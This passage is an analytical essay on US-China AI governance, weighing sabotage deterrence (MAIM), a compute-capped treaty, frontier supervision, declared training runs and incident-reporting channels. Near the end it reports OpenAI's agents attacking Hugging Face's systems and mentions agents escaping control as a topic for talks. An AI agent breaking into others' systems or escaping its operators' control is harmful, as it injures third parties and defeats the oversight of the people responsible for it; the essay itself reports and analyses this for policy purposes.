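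Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, by most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to disrupt it. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said exactly how destructive, yet no rival has tested the threat. Courts likewise apply words such as "reasonable" without defining them exactly. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threshold as empty as "AGI", or human-level AI, would not work, but they think governments could clarify an imprecise line through continuing talks. If talks failed, the rival would learn from the first small acts of sabotage that it had gone too far.

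The comparison with cyberattacks is weaker than it looks. The American threshold is vague, but everyone would know if a power grid failed. If a company removed the last people from its research, its data centres would look the same as before. Early sabotage may also communicate a rival's objection poorly, because developers might not notice the damage straight away or might mistake it for an ordinary fault. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, adds that it would be hard to establish who was responsible. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the risk of sabotage can deter whether or not the victim knows who did it. That is true of the risk in general, but a victim cannot respond to one rival's particular objection without knowing which rival objected.

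The best reply from MAIM's proponents is that many of these dangers come from the race itself. Governments would spy on one another's AI projects, and might attack them, even if nobody had named the practice. The proponents at least recommend talks, inspections and an escalation ladder with gradual steps. Hendrycks edits AI Frontiers, which published both the critique about observation and his answer to it.

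### Whether the threat would stop anyone

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, point out that a state that stops its programme loses much the same thing as one whose programme a rival destroys. The state may therefore as well continue and hope its programme survives.

Suppose that winning the race is worth 100 units to a state and the project costs 5. If sabotage succeeds with probability *s*, the state can expect to gain 100(1 − *s*) − 5 from trying and nothing from holding back, so it will hold back only if *s* is above 95%. If sabotage works half the time, each successful attack would also have to do more than 90 units of other damage to deter the state. MIRI similarly argues that delay alone is unlikely to deter a state that believes its survival is at stake, so the attacker would have to threaten assets unrelated to AI, which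 would raise the risk of war.

The blurred line makes this sum worse for the attacker. If the dangerous project is also the next commercial product, customers may repay the 5 units, and then it makes sense for the host state to try unless sabotage is certain. But the host state also has a large industry to lose. Threatening the data centres that serve its businesses might deter it more than threatening a secret laboratory, but it would also mean threatening its whole economy.

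MIRI doubts that sabotage would be almost certain to work. A developer whose training run is corrupted can go back to an earlier saved version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In two series of exercises simulating the race, which MIRI admits are a limited sample, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's projects and slowed them without stopping them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also expects deterrence to slow progress without halting it permanently, but counts the slowdown as a benefit. It warns that if developers protected their projects well against hacking and other sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles.

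### States that are always close to the line

Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Brazil all enrich uranium, and none of them has nuclear weapons. Other governments accept their plants partly because making a bomb would still require enriching uranium well beyond what their reactors need, which inspectors could detect, and then building the weapon. Strategists call this unused ability latent.

A state that hosts a frontier AI developer has fewer steps left. For hacking, the dangerous model already exists, and the government needs only unfiltered access to it. Fully automated AI research is further off, but the same companies already have the agents, chips and training code it would require. A state can also move towards the line without its government deciding to. Iran had to choose to enrich uranium to 60%, and other states could learn something about its intentions from that choice. Claude's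 share of Anthropic's research grew because of commercial competition, so a rival state that watched it rise would learn little about what Washington wanted.

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American efforts to pre-empt Iran's nuclear programme. That comparison should worry supporters of deterrence, because the bombing of Iran's plants also deprived other governments of their best means of monitoring its uranium. An attack on AI data centres could have the same effect, and the problem would be worse because a developer can move copies of its weights much more easily than Iran can move uranium.

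### What restraint would cost

The uranium limit has cost the civil nuclear industry very little. The world's power reactors generate about 2,700 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, worth roughly $216 billion at an assumed $80 per megawatt-hour. Nearly all of it comes from fuel enriched to far below 20%, so governments could ban weapons-grade material without closing a power station.

AI companies would have much more to give up. Reuters, citing one unnamed source, reported that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026. In September, Axios cited unnamed sources who put OpenAI's near $70 billion. If both figures are right, the two companies had combined annualized revenue of about $135 billion, mostly from models at or near the frontier. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to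 Tom's Hardware. That is more than three times the estimated value of the world's nuclear electricity. Some of the spending is for ordinary cloud computing, but much of it is based on expected demand for better AI.

A ban on more advanced models would let companies keep earning revenue from the models they have, but it would remove the growth that investors have paid for. The leading country would also lose more than the one behind. Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) says that Trump was reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

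### A limit set far below the danger

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty written at MIRI, is the most detailed proposal for a ban. It deals with the lack of a clear line between dangerous and commercial AI by setting its limit well below any level known to be dangerous. The United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibited new training runs above 10²⁴ operations and allowed runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ only with its approval and monitoring. The researchers say that nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous abilities, so they prefer a limit that is too low to one that is too high.

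Such a limit falls within the range of computing used to train commercial models. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and gpt-oss-120b slightly more, so no company could legally train a new model on the scale of either. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still make narrow ones, such as those for self-driving cars. The researchers concede that the agreement would give up some benefits of AI, end the American lead and impose costs on industry and financial markets. They accept this because they think superintelligence could cause human extinction.

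Anyone with more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at a third of their top speed, they would take 22 days to reach the monitoring threshold and almost six years to reach the prohibition threshold. That is a reasonable safety margin as long as algorithms don't improve. The table shows what happens if they improve threefold a year, the rate the researchers use.

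| Years of progress in algorithms | Operations needed to match today's 10²⁴ model | Time on 16 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 5.9 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 2 years |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 8 months |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 2.6 months |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 27 days |

A few months after the last row, training the same model would take fewer than 10²² operations and would need no approval. The draft therefore also restricts research. Governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and require approved training methods for runs between the two thresholds. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the research they want to stop. They hope to keep the restrictions narrow but expect them to be somewhat broad within AI.

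Under the research ban, officials would have to judge each project by where it might lead, which the low compute limit was meant to avoid. A method that makes a commercial chatbot cheaper to train also makes a superintelligence cheaper to train.

One of the draft's assumptions may also be out of date. Scher and colleagues write that governments need to halt AI development before anyone trains a model whose use could cause catastrophic harm, because after that they would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. OpenAI has since rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity. That rating makes a treaty that leaves existing models alone harder to defend, though it does not mean that Astra could cause a catastrophe on the scale the researchers fear. The draft's chip inspectors could check what kind of work a data centre does, but telling dangerous use from ordinary use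 would require far more intrusive inspection.

They also worry about breakout. A country that left the agreement would still have its chips and might build superintelligence quickly. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them could lengthen the time needed to a decade or more, but they chose a milder agreement so that people could keep using current AI.

### Supervising the frontier instead of banning it

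Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a threshold a hundred times higher, 10²⁶ operations, with lighter requirements for developers above it. Governments would supervise large training runs, and an international agency would certify each country's supervisory system. A country without a certified system could not import the most advanced chips. The threshold would rise over time so that it covered only the newest models from perhaps five to ten very large companies.

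Belfield's rules apply to the commercial frontier itself, so they need no line between dangerous and commercial AI. A company could keep selling its models if it accepted inspection. But a moving threshold guarantees only supervision, so a government that wanted to stop at some level of ability would need another rule.

Belfield's scheme relies on the chip supply chain, which is more concentrated than the nuclear one. The goods that nuclear suppliers control each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in chip production have one to three. He says his proposals would be much less motivating if training stopped needing so much computing power.

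Controlling chips lets a country pressure others, but it does not create a shared interest in restraint. Hatz reviews an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the nuclear non-proliferation treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to limit the spread of the bomb. Boudreaux doubts that the major powers will reach a similar agreement on AI until they share an idea of what stability would mean. A rule on chip imports could restrain third countries before then, as export controls already do, but it would not settle how far the United States and China may go with AI.

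### Warning instead of a cap

Daley proposes a bargain between the two powers that leaves both free to develop what they like. Each would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computing, and only undeclared runs would break the agreement. The threshold would serve only as a warning indicator, so setting it at the wrong level would do less harm than under a ban.

The warning has value only if neither side expects a small lead to last. A state that thinks it can win outright has no reason to tell its rival how close it is. Daley admits that he assumes a shared interest in avoiding surprise and does not establish one.

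Even this modest bargain requires inspectors, who can learn more than they need to verify it. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. The Americans wanted inspections because instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but inspections were also a chance to spy. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests. For AI, a record of how a cluster's chips were used might reveal how fast a laboratory runs its experiments, how reliable its equipment is and how quickly its government could mobilise computing power in a crisis.

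Daley expects fears of spying and doubts about compliance to reinforce each other. A state that fears spying will release less data, which leaves its rival less sure that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement then use that doubt to demand more intrusive checks. Better AI for analysing the data can make the problem worse, because it extracts more secrets as well as finding more violations. He suggests designing the monitoring so that the inspected state can verify exactly what each check discloses, a property he calls filterability. Researchers have reduced the leakage of secrets in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown that their methods would work against a determined state.

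Monitors also need to find forbidden runs quickly. If they discover one after the developer has trained and copied the model, the discovery is still informative but comes too late to serve as a warning. Experts spent two decades preparing the verification system for the nuclear test ban, but Daley thinks an AI counterpart would have to work in short cycles that could be revised as the technology changed.

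### Rules about conduct and incidents

States can avoid the line by agreeing on what their systems may do. In 2024 Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. That promise does not depend on how capable a model is, and it does not require either country to give up trade. It is hard to verify, but cheating would bring little advantage because each government has its own reasons to keep a machine from starting a nuclear war. The oral understanding on autonomous military action that Bessent described in November 2026 is much broader, and an army might gain something by cheating on it.

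The two governments have gone furthest on incidents. They agreed in May 2026 to begin talks and in September to open a channel for reporting serious AI incidents to each other. On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He has suggested the talks could cover agents that escape control and the spread of hacking and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. These topics concern accidents and third parties, where the rivals' interests overlap, and avoid what either country may build.

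The September announcement did not settle when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it or what each side would disclose, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). The China specialist Paul Triolo says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other. He thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

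A threshold based on damage is easier to agree on than one for models, because both sides can judge the damage without deciding what kind of AI caused it. It comes too late to prevent the first incident, but negotiators could learn from repeated reports which abilities to worry about.

The United States does not yet have the domestic half in federal law. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The companies joined voluntarily, and nobody can enforce the accord in court. It covers how a company runs itself, so it applies whatever model the company builds. But an auditor who answers to the company gives Beijing little assurance.

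Even a developer that wanted to report promptly might not know it had anything to report. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese hospital in the same way, Beijing could know about the attack for days before Washington had anything to send through the channel.
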